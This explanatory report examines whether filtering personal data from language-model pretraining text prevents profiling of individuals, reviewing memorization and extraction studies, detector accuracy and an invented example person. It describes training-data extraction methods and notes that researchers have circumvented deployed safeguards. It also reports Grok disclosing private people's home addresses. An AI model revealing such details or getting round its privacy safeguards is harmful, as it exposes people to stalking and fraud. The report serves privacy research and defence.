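# Filtering personal information from pretraining data as a safeguard against profiling individuals

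## What is the proposal, and what would it have to prevent?

Filtering personal information from pretraining data is a proposed safeguard for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers remove, replace or ignore details about identifiable people in the text from which a model first learns, so that the finished model can reveal less about them. In *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, a Stanford University policy brief, King and Saade (2026) urge lawmakers to require this filtering. Some developers already do it. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the scrubbing of sensitive personal details from all pretraining data among the safety measures for a new language model.

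The safety concern is profiling, which means assembling facts about one person into a description that someone can use. A stalker may want a home address, a fraudster may want a birthday and a phone number, and a government may want the name behind a social media account that criticizes it. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) cites a sharp rise in death threats against US federal judges in 2025 as one reason to treat home addresses as dangerous information. Whether filtering the pretraining data would hinder a stalker, fraudster or government depends on how a model helps them.

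### How a model comes to hold facts about people

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. A program cuts a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's guesses are close to random at first. The program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to give the actual next token a higher probability. After enough rounds, the model has learned grammar and what Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls "basic facts about the world".

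A model learns facts during training because they improve its predictions. It can reliably complete "The capital of Peru is" only if its weights somehow encode Lima, and training treats a sentence that gives a dentist's mobile number the same way. A fact that appears on thousands of pages pushes the weights in the same direction thousands of times, while a fact on a single page may leave no usable trace. Researchers say a model has memorized a text or a fact when the trace is strong enough for the model to reproduce it.

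Language models do not store text as a database does, as both OpenAI and Anthropic stress about their own models, but they can still reproduce it. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) found that one openly available model repeated 13.6% of 483 contact details and internet addresses exactly. For profiling, the exact wording matters less than the link between a person and a fact. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) defines personal data in a model as an association between a human, a property and a value (such as a named teacher, birthplace, Leeds) that the model has learned well enough for someone to recover it.

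Web text is full of such links. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, some of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Text collected this way includes staff directories, obituaries, forum threads, race results, public records and the contents of data breaches that somebody has posted online, although developers do not gather it to study individuals. King and Saade note that researchers have found US Social Security numbers in some training sets. They also point out that much of the material that was public all along used to be safe in practice because nobody came across it, and that collection on this scale ends that obscurity.

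### What a filter takes out

OpenAI (2025) says it first excludes sites known to aggregate personal data, then removes duplicate content, since repetition makes memorization more likely. Finally, it runs a detector that masks personal details in the remaining text while keeping the words around them. Loss masking is a gentler variant that keeps the detail in the text as context but doesn't train the model to predict it. These methods can miss personal information, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of its training data may still include it.

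A filter's protection depends on what its detector looks for. Most filters target personally identifiable information (PII), the details that can single a person out, such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. Biographical data is a looser category that covers prose linking jobs, places, family and events to a named person. It mostly lacks the recognisable format that PII often has, and developers want to keep some of it because users expect a model to know who Marie Curie was. OpenAI designed its detector to distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private individual's contact details. Even with names masked, a sentence about the only vet in a certain village, who lost a council election by four votes, identifies someone without containing any of the PII that most filters target.

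### One person, three routes to a profile

Dorota Pell, an invented example, is a hospital physiotherapist who has never sought publicity. The hospital's staff page gives her name, job title and work email address. A local newspaper once quoted her in a story about flooding and printed her age and village. She posts on a parenting forum as "marshwren", where she mentions weekend shifts, a divorce and the flood, but never her name. Someone with a grudge against her wants to know her home address and daily routine.

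That person could ask a model about Dorota Pell without giving it documents or a search tool. The answer then has to come from the weights. Pretraining must have included the staff page or the news story, and the model must have learned from it to connect her name with the hospital or the village. Two pages among trillions of tokens would teach that connection only weakly. Staufer notes that models are poor at reconstructing unique details about people who appear rarely, and may make up attributes instead. Filtering directly changes what the model can learn about her. If the filter masks her name in the news story, that story no longer teaches the model to connect her name with the village.

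Alternatively, the misuser could paste in marshwren's posts and ask where the writer lives. This is attribute inference, which a model can do without any stored information about Dorota, given general information such as which rivers flooded in which year and how hospital rotas work. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, reproduce an example in which an unnamed commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre that points to Melbourne. A filter for personal information is not designed to delete a page about Melbourne's traffic rules. It could weaken inference only as a side effect, if removing people from the text also left the model with less information about places, jobs and habits. King and Saade consider it an open question whether a model could still predict removed personal information from other data.

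With a search tool, the model can fetch the current staff page and news story. It might also find that marshwren and the woman in the newspaper describe the same flood in the same terms. Linking the account to her name would be deanonymization, and the combined profile would contain information that does not appear on any single page. In this case, the weights have to supply skill at reading and searching, while the facts come from live pages, which a pretraining filter does not edit.

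Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, draw much the same distinctions when they describe a model as a data store, an inference engine or a search engine. These roles can overlap in practice. If the weights already link Dorota to the flood, a model reading marshwren's posts might produce her name without searching, and a filter could then remove the last step of the inference. According to *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), it is unclear how such privacy risks relate to one another and whether they share causes.

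A correct answer also isn't enough to tell whether a chatbot learned the information in training or looked it up. In December 2025 the journalist Harrison Dupré reported in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had given correct current home addresses for 10 of 33 people who were not public figures. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, points out that in the published screenshots at least some of the addresses were credited to a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data. Grok had probably looked those addresses up, in which case filtering its training data would have made no difference.

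### Who is at risk, and from whom

A model's weights encode facts about public figures most strongly, because thousands of pages repeat them. By design, filtering protects these people least, since developers mean to keep their biographies in the training data. It can still usefully remove a judge's or an executive's home address or private phone number.

A model has less to recall about private people with a small web presence, such as Dorota under her own name, so search accounts for more of their exposure. They also run the risk of a wrong answer. In about a dozen of Harrison Dupré's tests, Grok returned details of other people, often namesakes. Such mistakes are still harmful, because they could send an angry visitor to the wrong home.

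Pseudonymous writers depend on nobody connecting their account to their name. A name filter will mask little in marshwren's posts, and someone could still identify her from what the posts imply and by comparing them with other material online.

The misuser's access to the model matters as much as the victim's visibility. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, and filtering is only one of several safeguards there, because the developer can also train the model to refuse, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anthropic trains Claude not to disclose personal data from its training text, particularly about people who are not public figures. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all declined requests comparable to those that Grok answered. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government entities, whose users asked ChatGPT who funded an X account critical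 of the government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. The model returned only public information, which contained neither answer, and OpenAI banned the accounts.

An open-weight model is one that anybody can download and run privately. The developer cannot monitor such a copy, and its refusals are fragile. King and Saade cite research in which further training on harmful examples broke the guardrails of an OpenAI model. The case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models, because a fact that never entered the weights cannot be extracted from them. However, a misuser can connect a downloaded model to a search tool or give it documents about the target, which weakens the case.

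### Protecting data and protecting people

The proposal has two aims. One is privacy, which means keeping a model from revealing what was in its training data, and the other is safety, which means keeping it from helping someone target a person. Developers and regulators may have good legal and ethical reasons to pursue privacy alone, but success at either aim is weak evidence of success at the other.

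*Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example of work on the privacy aim. Its filter uses a public reference model to find surprising stretches of text, such as passwords or private values, and suppresses learning from them. In fine-tuning experiments, which continue the training of an existing model, the filter cut the approximate extraction of private values from 66.3% to 2.3%. This is a large reduction in extraction, but it doesn't show what the same model could infer from a stranger's forum posts.

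*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues in general terms that protecting data also protects privacy when one unit of data holds all the private information about a person, because that unit can be removed. This is rarely true of natural language. Information about Dorota is spread over a staff page, a newspaper and several years of posts, some of which identify her only when combined.

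Suppose a perfect filter removed every page that mentions her from the pretraining data. Extraction tests would find nothing, and the privacy aim would be fully met, but her pursuer could still paste in her posts or run a search. Chen and colleagues tested something close to this situation with 30 consenting computer scientists. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, returned no correct facts about them without search, while 70.61% of the facts it returned with search were correct. Academics publish an unusual amount about themselves, so the second figure probably overstates what search would find about a physiotherapist. Still, the test shows that a model can be useful for profiling a person even if it recalls almost nothing about them. A model can also leak training data without endangering anyone, for example by reciting a hospital's switchboard number.

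Research has concentrated on leakage. Mireshghallah and Li used a language model to sort 1,322 papers on AI privacy, published at eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, by the kind of incident each could help identify or prevent. Leakage of training data accounted for 48.4% and exposure of users' chats for 43.6%. Only 5.8% dealt with indirect attribute inference, and 0.2%, or two or three papers, with gathering scattered public facts about a person. These shares are approximate, because the model disagreed with a human reader on 4% of a sample of 50 papers, an error rate about as large as the smaller categories. The scheme also counts an older family of "attribute inference attacks" as training-data leakage, but neither problem changes the broad imbalance.

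Mireshghallah and Li conclude that the field has overrated the verbatim repetition of pretraining data as a threat. Subramani and colleagues, having measured such repetition, recommend that developers filter aggressively. The two positions are less opposed than they look, since a leak can be real and worth closing while contributing little to most profiles. Deciding how much it contributes takes a comparison between two models that differ only in the filter, on the same profiling task and with the same documents and tools to hand:

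benefit of filtering = success rate of the unfiltered model − success rate of the filtered model

The comparison has to cover recall, inference and search separately, because filtering may help a lot when the model works from memory but not at all once it can read Dorota's staff page. It also has to weigh any benefit against whatever else the filtered model has lost, from knowledge of public figures to general skill with language.

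## How much personal information do models memorize?

The benefit of filtering depends on how much personal information an unfiltered model recalls, and published estimates vary widely. Models reproduce between about 1% and about 20% of the email addresses in their training text, and the rate drops close to zero when the prompt gives no hint of the answer. Much of the variation comes from which addresses researchers test and how much of the surrounding text they include in the prompt.

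### Three kinds of extraction

Researchers measure memorization by prompting a model and checking its output against the training data. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of test by what the prompt contains.

In verbatim extraction, the tester prompts the model with the text that immediately precedes a personal detail in the training data. For example, the tester would copy the hospital's staff page up to Dorota Pell's email address, then see whether the model continues with the address. In associative extraction, the tester writes a new sentence containing the person's name, and perhaps one other known detail, and sees whether the model supplies the address. In cue-free extraction, the tester asks for email addresses without naming anyone and checks whether any of them belong to real people in the training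 data.

A model's ability to associate a name with personal details matters most for profiling, because someone who wants to find a particular person starts with that person's name. Anyone who can supply the exact text before an address probably has the page open already and can read the address there. Extraction without cues can expose real people, but an attacker can't use it to target a chosen person. Verbatim tests are still informative, because a detail that a model reproduces when given the exact preceding text may also come out under a prompt that an attacker could realistically write.

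Early work on extraction showed the difference between memorizing personal information and associating it with a person. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce training passages containing a person's name, email address and phone number. In *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) tested whether an attacker could use this to get a particular person's details. They tried to extract 3,238 email addresses in the Enron corpus, a public archive of a failed energy company's emails, from GPT-Neo, a family of open models. The largest model completed 8.8% of the addresses correctly when given the 200 tokens before each one, but only 0% to 1.2%, depending on the prompt's wording, when given just the owner's name.

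Huang and colleagues also found that the model could get many answers right without having memorized anything about the person. When they showed it five other addresses from the same organisation, it got 37% of the target addresses right, but a simple rule that built addresses from names got 47%. Lukas and colleagues reported in 2023 that leakage grew with model size and duplication in the training data, and persisted after they scrubbed personal details from the text.

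### Reproducing contact details from the Pile

Subramani and colleagues' figure of 13.6% comes from a verbatim test. They ran pattern-matching detectors over the Pile, a public training set of 383 billion tokens, and checked a sample of the results by hand, which left 483 genuine items. The published percentages imply that 214 were email addresses, 127 were IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet) and 142 were North American phone numbers.

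They then tested six Pythia models, all trained on the Pile, ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters (weights). For each item, the researchers supplied up to 80 of the tokens that preceded it and had the model pick the most probable next token at every step. An item counted only if the model reproduced it exactly.

| Model size | Email addresses | IP addresses | Phone numbers | Phone numbers with +1 |
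|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 410 million | 8.4% | 7.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.4 billion | 16.4% | 11.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% |

Larger models reproduced more email and IP addresses, but the increase stopped at 2.8 billion parameters. Phone numbers showed no clear trend, and the counts were small, with the largest model reproducing six of the 142 correctly.

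The overall 13.6% therefore depends heavily on the mix of items in the sample. The researchers estimate that the Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses and about 300,000 phone numbers, so phone numbers make up a far larger share of the sample than of the training set. They also chose the sample to cover different kinds of source, from academic papers to dialogue. The sample shows that exact reproduction is common for some kinds of detail, but the percentage does not apply to the Pile as a whole.

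To study shorter prompts, Subramani and colleagues used a similarity score instead of exact matches:

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits needed to correct the answer ÷ length of the true item)

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and an answer with the right domain but the wrong username earns partial credit. The score fell as the prompt got shorter, but the largest model still averaged 0.34 with only 10 tokens of context. Because of partial credit, this average is not the share of items the model recovered. Partial answers can still reveal information, such as the region an area code points to, and the models reproduced area codes about five times as often as full phone numbers.

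### Memory or a good guess?

A model can sometimes complete an address correctly without having seen it. If the prompt mentions Dorota Pell and Harrowmere Hospital, general knowledge of how employers construct email addresses may be enough. Luo and colleagues argue that researchers have often mistaken this kind of guess for memory, and they propose a measure of how much of the answer a prompt gives away:

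cue = length of the longest run of characters that the prompt and the answer share ÷ length of the answer

They first convert both texts to lower case and delete spaces and punctuation. For an email address, they calculate the cue separately for the local part (before the @) and the domain (after it, without the ending such as ".com"). They then average the two, weighted by length:

email cue = (local length × local cue + domain length × domain cue) ÷ (local length + domain length)

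Suppose Dorota's address is dorota.pell@harrowmere.example and the prompt contains only her name. The local part becomes "dorotapell", whose 10 characters all appear in the prompt in the same order, so its cue is 1. The domain "harrowmere" also has 10 characters, but the longest run it shares with her name is "ro", so its cue is 0.2. The email cue is (10 × 1 + 10 × 0.2) ÷ 20 = 0.6. Adding the hospital's name to the prompt would raise it to 1.

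Suppose the hospital had instead given her the address dp417@harrowmere.example. The longest run that "dp417" shares with her name is one letter out of five characters, so the local cue is 0.2 and the email cue is (5 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.2) ÷ 15 = 0.2. If a model produced this address from her name alone, memorization would be by far the most likely explanation. Luo and colleagues use the term cue-resistant memorization for correct answers to prompts whose cue is below a chosen threshold.

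They applied the measure to mGPT, a family of multilingual models with up to 13 billion parameters, using nearly 49,000 passages in 32 languages from the models' public training data. Each passage linked one name to an email address and a phone number. Given the preceding 100 tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The smallest model, with 560 million parameters, reproduced 0.23% and 0.03%.

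Even these few successes depended mostly on hints in the prompt. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the average cue was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. When the cue was below 0.5, its success rate was close to zero in every language. The researchers also found that many of the successful phone number prompts already contained most of the digits, for instance in a fax number that differed only at the end. Their detailed results include a few cases of memorization without cues, such as a Belarusian email address that shared no characters with its prompt.

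When prompted with only a name, the same model was correct even less often, giving the right email address for 0.06% of prompts and the right phone number for under 0.01%. About 80% of the correct email addresses across the models were at Gmail, where people often use their own names as usernames. In the cue-free test, the model generated about 328 million tokens, which included 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. Some of its output was generic, such as addresses beginning "info@" or "service@".

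The strongest evidence that models guess some addresses comes from addresses that were not in the training data. Luo and colleagues collected 16,826 further passages and removed any whose email address occurred in the training data. At each level of cue, the models produced the remaining addresses at almost the same rate as addresses that were in the training data. Even a perfect filter may therefore not stop a model from producing an address that follows the pattern of a person's name.

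### How far the two results conflict

Pythia's 19.6% for email addresses is about 18 times mGPT's 1.08%. Differences between the models may not explain this gap, even though mGPT had to divide its capacity among 61 languages and Pythia's training data, the Pile, is mostly English. Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model also trained on the Pile, and it reproduced only 0.95% of the Enron addresses they tried.

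*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) tested the same GPT-J on web pages from the Pile, with 200 tokens of context. The model reproduced 726 of 4,695 email addresses, or 15.5%.

| Study | Model | Where the addresses came from | Reproduced exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | Enron emails, excluding Enron's own addresses | 8.8% |
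| Subramani and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9 billion | All parts of the Pile | 19.6% |
| Luo and colleagues | mGPT, 13 billion | Multilingual web pages | 1.08% |
| Luo and colleagues | GPT-J, 6 billion | Enron emails | 0.95% |
| Nazare and colleagues | GPT-J, 6 billion | Web pages in the Pile | 15.5% |

The same model can score 0.95% or 15.5%, so the choice of addresses and the test set-up evidently affect the score a great deal. Sampling probably explains part of the gap. Subramani and colleagues sampled occurrences of addresses, so an address that appeared 1,000 times in the Pile was far more likely to enter their sample than one that appeared once. Luo and colleagues looked for passages that linked a single name to an email address and a phone number, which may have favoured ordinary contact pages.

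The two groups also interpret a correct answer differently. Subramani and colleagues count every exact reproduction as memorization and did not measure how much the preceding text helped the model guess, so Pythia may have guessed some of its 42 correct email addresses from names in that text. It could not have guessed its 18 correct IP addresses from names, although a server log might repeat the same address within 80 tokens, which would let the model copy it.

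The cue test can err in the opposite direction by undercounting memorization. If a model had seen Dorota's address 1,000 times and then completed it from a prompt containing her name and employer, the test would not count that success as memorization, even though the model may have recalled the address. It is safer to treat the low-cue rate as a minimum for memorization in a given test and the overall success rate as a maximum.

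A model that correctly guesses a person's email address exposes it as fully as one that has memorized it. Removing the address from the training data prevents memorization but not guessing. Filters are therefore probably most useful for details that nobody could work out from a name, such as a mobile number or a home address.

### Size and repetition

*On the Privacy of LLMs* compared 315,000 outputs from seven models trained on the Pile, including four from the Pythia family, with a list of contact details in the Pile's copy of the Enron emails. The outputs contained 1,843 of 86,689 email addresses (2.1%) and 1,091 of 27,262 phone numbers (4.0%). The true totals are probably higher, because the list did not cover details from the rest of the Pile.

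Models often generate made-up contact details, so their output had to be checked against a list. In one set of runs, a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters produced an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, and only 27 were on the list. Counting all of them would have overstated the verified leakage about sixtyfold.

Larger models leaked many more real email addresses. When prompted with the layout of an email but no names or other content, the Pythia model with 160 million parameters produced 6 real addresses per run, while the one with 1.4 billion produced 263. GPT-J averaged 374 from 5,000 such prompts, nearly as many as the 413 it produced when the prompts contained real training text. The share of address-like strings that were real also rose with model size, from 0.3% for the smallest Pythia model to 7.5% for GPT-J.

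Repetition had an even clearer effect. The researchers recovered 3 of the 1,806 email addresses that appeared once in the training data (0.2%) and 1,191 of the 4,422 that appeared at least 50 times (26.9%). The rate stayed below 1% for addresses with up to 13 occurrences, then climbed quickly. The rate for phone numbers rose similarly, from 1.4% to 26.3%. An office worker's address can easily reach 50 occurrences, because every reply in an email thread may copy the signature.

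These figures have the same ambiguity as Subramani and colleagues' results. A model might guess a real Enron address by combining a common first name and surname with the company's standard format. The researchers acknowledge this but still count the address as leaked because it belongs to a real person. However, guessing alone would not easily explain why success depends so strongly on repetition, unless the most repeated addresses were also the easiest to guess.

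*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in whether fine-tuned models memorized a detail and revealed it. Details in document headers were among the most frequent in one dataset, but the models memorized them only when the researchers raised the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, about tenfold. The headers were irrelevant to the task the models were learning. Irrelevance may protect a detail less in pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting nearly everything.

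### When the wording or the language changes

An attacker who lacks the original page has to prompt the model with different wording. Nazare and colleagues measured how much this matters by altering the English passages that came before an email address, phone number or Twitter handle. They translated the passages into French, Italian, Spanish and German, keeping the meaning and structure as close as possible. They also wrote looser paraphrases that changed the vocabulary, the sentence structure and the order in which people and organisations appeared.

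Translation weakened extraction much less in multilingual models. After translation, GPT-J, which was trained mainly on English, gave only 15% to 17% as many correct email addresses as before. Qwen2.5 7B, a multilingual model from Alibaba, gave 59% to 69% as many. The researchers searched the web for 200 translated passages of each type and found no exact copies, so the models had probably not trained on the translations.

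This suggests that a multilingual model can store a detail in a form it can retrieve in several languages. But Nazare and colleagues did not control for cues such as a person's name or employer, which usually look the same in French as in English. A multilingual model may simply be better at using those cues in a French sentence.

Paraphrasing had a larger effect. Only about a quarter to a third of the originally correct email addresses and Twitter handles were still correct after an English paraphrase, and about a tenth after a paraphrase in another language. A paraphrase would normally keep the names, so hints from names cannot explain all of the original recall. Much of the recall seems to depend on particular wording, which helps explain why associative tests find so little and suggests that the verbatim rates overstate what someone could get by asking about Dorota in their own words.

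### Public figures and newer models

Models usually associate personal information only weakly with the person it describes, but famous people are an exception. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* tested Llama 3.2, an open-weight model from Meta, by asking it about 28 public figures, including actors, athletes, politicians and federal judges, with instructions not to search the internet. The model gave a precise birthday in 100% of cases, a consistent email address in 58% and a consistent home address in 54%.

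The birthdays are the most reliable part of this result. For a later experiment, the researchers checked 21 public figures' birthdays against Wikipedia. For each model they tested at scale, they also found 500 people whose birth dates the model gave in at least half of 100 attempts. A "consistent" answer can still be wrong, because a model can repeat a false address every time, so the 54% does not show that Llama 3.2 had memorized half of these people's real home addresses. For later tests that needed email and home addresses, the researchers trained synthetic ones into the models wherever the existing answers varied or made no sense.

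*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger collection of facts, a database that researchers had built by questioning a frontier model. The database recorded a gender for 270,694 subjects and a religion for 81,675, but a phone number for only two, an email address for one and a street address for none. The few contact details belonged to organisations. Religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation appeared mainly where they were relevant to a person's fame.

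The near absence of contact details might mean that the model had not memorized them, or that its developer had trained it to withhold them. A deployed model's failure to output personal information is therefore poor evidence that it has not memorized any. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), researchers have circumvented such safeguards at scale and extracted training text from deployed proprietary systems.

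The English results from Nazare and colleagues more directly check memorization in open-weight models. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters reproduced 329 of the 4,695 email addresses (7.0%) and 388 of 3,000 phone numbers (12.9%). Qwen2.5 7B reproduced 7.0% of the addresses and 9.5% of the phone numbers. Neither developer has confirmed using the pages in question, so some of the addresses may never have been in the training data. The phone number rates are surprisingly high compared with Pythia's, and this may be because the 200 tokens of context in the prompt sometimes included the same number or a similar one, as Luo and colleagues found in their own data.

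### What models know about private people

Staufer compared 100 well-known people with 100 lesser-known ones, all from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. The test covered occupation, language, birthplace, sex or gender, and citizenship. For each fact, the model scored the true value against 100 false ones in 11 differently worded sentences. Staufer also adjusted the scores for what the model would predict about an unspecified person or someone with a similar name. Without that adjustment, a model could score well by associating Polish names with Polish citizenship.

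By a strict measure of consistency across the wordings, Llama 3.1 8B had memorized 38.8% of the facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known people. When one successful wording was enough, the rate for well-known people rose above 80% for every type of fact. The strict measure better shows how firmly a model has memorized a fact, while the looser one better reflects what an attacker could learn by trying several questions. The test is still easier than real extraction, because the model only has to rank the correct answer above others, not produce it unaided.

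Model size increased recall less consistently here than in the tests of contact details. Llama 3.1 70B scored 18.7% for the lesser-known group, below the 8B model. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, scored 6.9% and failed on every fact for 46 of the 100 people. Staufer suggests that its developer may have filtered or deduplicated the training data, but outsiders cannot confirm this from the scores.

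Everyone in the lesser-known group still has a Wikidata entry, which Dorota does not, so the closest evidence for someone like her is indirect. Addresses that appeared only a few times in the Pile were almost never reproduced, which is consistent with GPT-4o recalling nothing correct about Chen and colleagues' volunteers. Most private people are protected by the small number of copies of their details, but that number can grow without their knowledge. A private person whose details many sites have copied, perhaps after a data breach or a viral post, could be much more exposed.

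Tests based on names and contact details can also miss what a model has learned about someone. *Hubble* (2025) describes models built to study memorization, with biographies and chat conversations inserted into the training data. It reports early experiments in which even small models trained on chat histories indirectly revealed the personas of the people chatting. A model could similarly learn about Marshwren's shift work and divorce from the posts, with no name attached for an associative test to use.

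## How is personal information found and removed from training text?

Developers usually filter text in the order OpenAI describes. They remove whole sites first, then duplicates, and finally individual details, so that the slowest tools process the least text. Most of these stages would leave a newspaper story about someone like Dorota Pell unchanged.

### Leaving out sites and duplicates

Adding a people-search site to a blocklist removes every profile on the site from the training text. This reduces profiling risk efficiently, because the profiles already link a name to an address, relatives and former homes. But it only works for listed sites that exist mainly to publish personal data. Nobody would block a hospital's or local newspaper's whole site because of one staff page or story, and blocking a people-search site doesn't remove profiles copied into forum threads elsewhere.

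For *Apertus*, an open model from Swiss universities, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) instead excluded sites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. They checked up to two million large web domains for robots.txt files, in which site owners state what automated crawlers may collect. If an owner had opted out by January 2025, they removed the site's pages from every crawl since 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. The site owner makes this choice, however, so the newspaper decides whether a model trains on Dorota's story.

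Removing duplicates reduces the repetition that drives memorization, but developers usually compare whole pages or long passages, so an email signature that appears in 50 different messages can survive. Deduplication is also expensive, which is partly why *GlotCC* (2024), a web corpus for minority languages, supplies a digital fingerprint for each document but leaves the removal of duplicates to users.

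### Pattern matching

The most common way to find personal details is with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe how a string of characters looks. A pattern for email addresses might require some letters or digits, an @ sign, more letters, a dot and an ending such as "com". Regular expressions are fast enough to run over trillions of tokens. They suit details such as email addresses and credit card numbers, which *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* (Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues, 2023) ranks among the riskiest.

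How well a pattern works depends on how distinctive the format is. When Subramani and colleagues built their test set from the Pile, they checked about 250 detections of each type by hand. This gave them the precision of each detector, the share of its detections that are right, from which they estimated the number of real items:

expected real items = detections × precision

| Type of detail | Detections | Expected real items | Precision |
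|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16,389,977 | 12,623,478 | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7,801,628 | 4,411,309 | 57% |
| Phone numbers | 1,275,862 | 278,332 | 22% |
| Phone numbers with +1 | 172,326 | 28,987 | 17% |

Of 1,275,862 detections of phone numbers without a country code, 997,530 (78%) were false alarms. An @ sign rarely appears outside an email address, but a ten-digit number can be a part number, a book number or a measurement. One false alarm was 2147483647, the largest whole number that many computer programs can store, which begins with the area code for Dallas. These errors remained even after the researchers added rules to reject impossible area codes, obvious placeholders and numbers near words such as "ISBN". Almost none of the phone numbers found by the earlier detectors from *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), which lacked such rules, were real.

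The hand check measured false alarms but not misses, since nobody knows how many phone numbers the Pile contains. The phone patterns cover only North American formats, and none of the detectors covers names, home addresses or birthdays. *What's In My Big Data?* acknowledges that its searches find only a small proportion of the personal information in training text.

### Recognising names

Names have no fixed format, so finding them requires a model that uses the surrounding words. The standard technique is named entity recognition, in which a model trained on labelled examples marks stretches of text as the names of people, places or organisations. It can learn, for example, that "Pell" in "Pell said" is probably a person.

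To compare detectors, researchers combine precision with coverage, the share of true items that a detector finds, in a single score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. If 90% of the items a detector flags are personal information, but it finds only 10% of the personal information in the text, its F1 is 0.18, far below the average of the two figures, 0.5.

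On *PIIBench* (2026), a benchmark that merges ten public datasets, all eight published detectors scored below 0.14. *Fine-Tuning Over Architectural Complexity* (2026) gives the details for two popular tools. Microsoft's Presidio had a precision of 15.2% and a coverage of 12.7%, while the general name recogniser in the spaCy software library had 6.4% and 14.0%. These scores are poor evidence of how well the tools recognise names. A detector had to match both the exact boundaries and the exact category, so marking "Dr Pell" instead of "Pell" counted as a miss and a false alarm. The benchmark also covers 48 types of detail, most of which a general name recogniser was never meant to find.

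Name recognition also doesn't distinguish public figures such as Marie Curie from private individuals, and it is slow. Subramani and colleagues judged that tools such as Presidio perform slightly better than pattern matching but take too long to run on a pretraining corpus.

### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

Newer detectors are designed to solve both problems. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop. OpenAI (2026) built it by pretraining a language model to predict the next token, then replacing its output layer with one that labels each token in a text. Each layer can use 128 tokens on either side of the one being labelled. A final step chooses the most plausible sequence of labels, so that a full name or address is labelled as a single unit.

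The model has eight categories. Six cover details that belong to or identify a private person: names (including some usernames), addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web or IP addresses, and dates such as birthdays. The other two are account numbers and secrets such as passwords.

On PII-Masking-300k, a large set of synthetic texts, Privacy Filter had a coverage of 98.0% and a precision of 94.0%. It did worse in OpenAI's own stress tests. For these, the company generated about 1,200 sentences in which a clue such as "my home landline number" came before a personal detail, and about 1,200 examples that contained the detail alone.

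| Type of detail | Coverage with a clue before it | Coverage without a clue |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 100% | 96% |
| Names | 99% | 89% |
| Phone numbers | 92% | 32% |
| Dates | 89% | 22% |
| Addresses | 41% | 21% |

These examples are artificial, but web pages often list phone numbers and addresses in tables with no explanation beside them. The filter missed more than half of the addresses even with a clue, which is the most worrying result for someone in Dorota's position. OpenAI also warns that the filter may miss uncommon names and names that follow regional conventions.

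Tyagi and colleagues tested Privacy Filter on about 100,000 PIIBench texts. They scored individual characters, so a partly masked name earned partial credit and the results are not comparable with the earlier scores for Presidio and spaCy. They tested the filter as shipped and a version that masked anything whose estimated odds of being personal exceeded a threshold tuned on separate PIIBench texts. They also tested DeBERTa, an older type of language model, after fine-tuning it as a filter. About 5.6 million of the 35.4 million characters were personal, which lets us calculate how much ordinary text each detector masked by mistake.

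| Detector | Precision | Coverage | F1 | Ordinary characters masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter as shipped | 78.4% | 20.5% | 0.325 | 1% |
| Privacy Filter, tuned threshold | 43.5% | 62.5% | 0.513 | 15% |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 78.2% | 78.7% | 0.785 | 4% |

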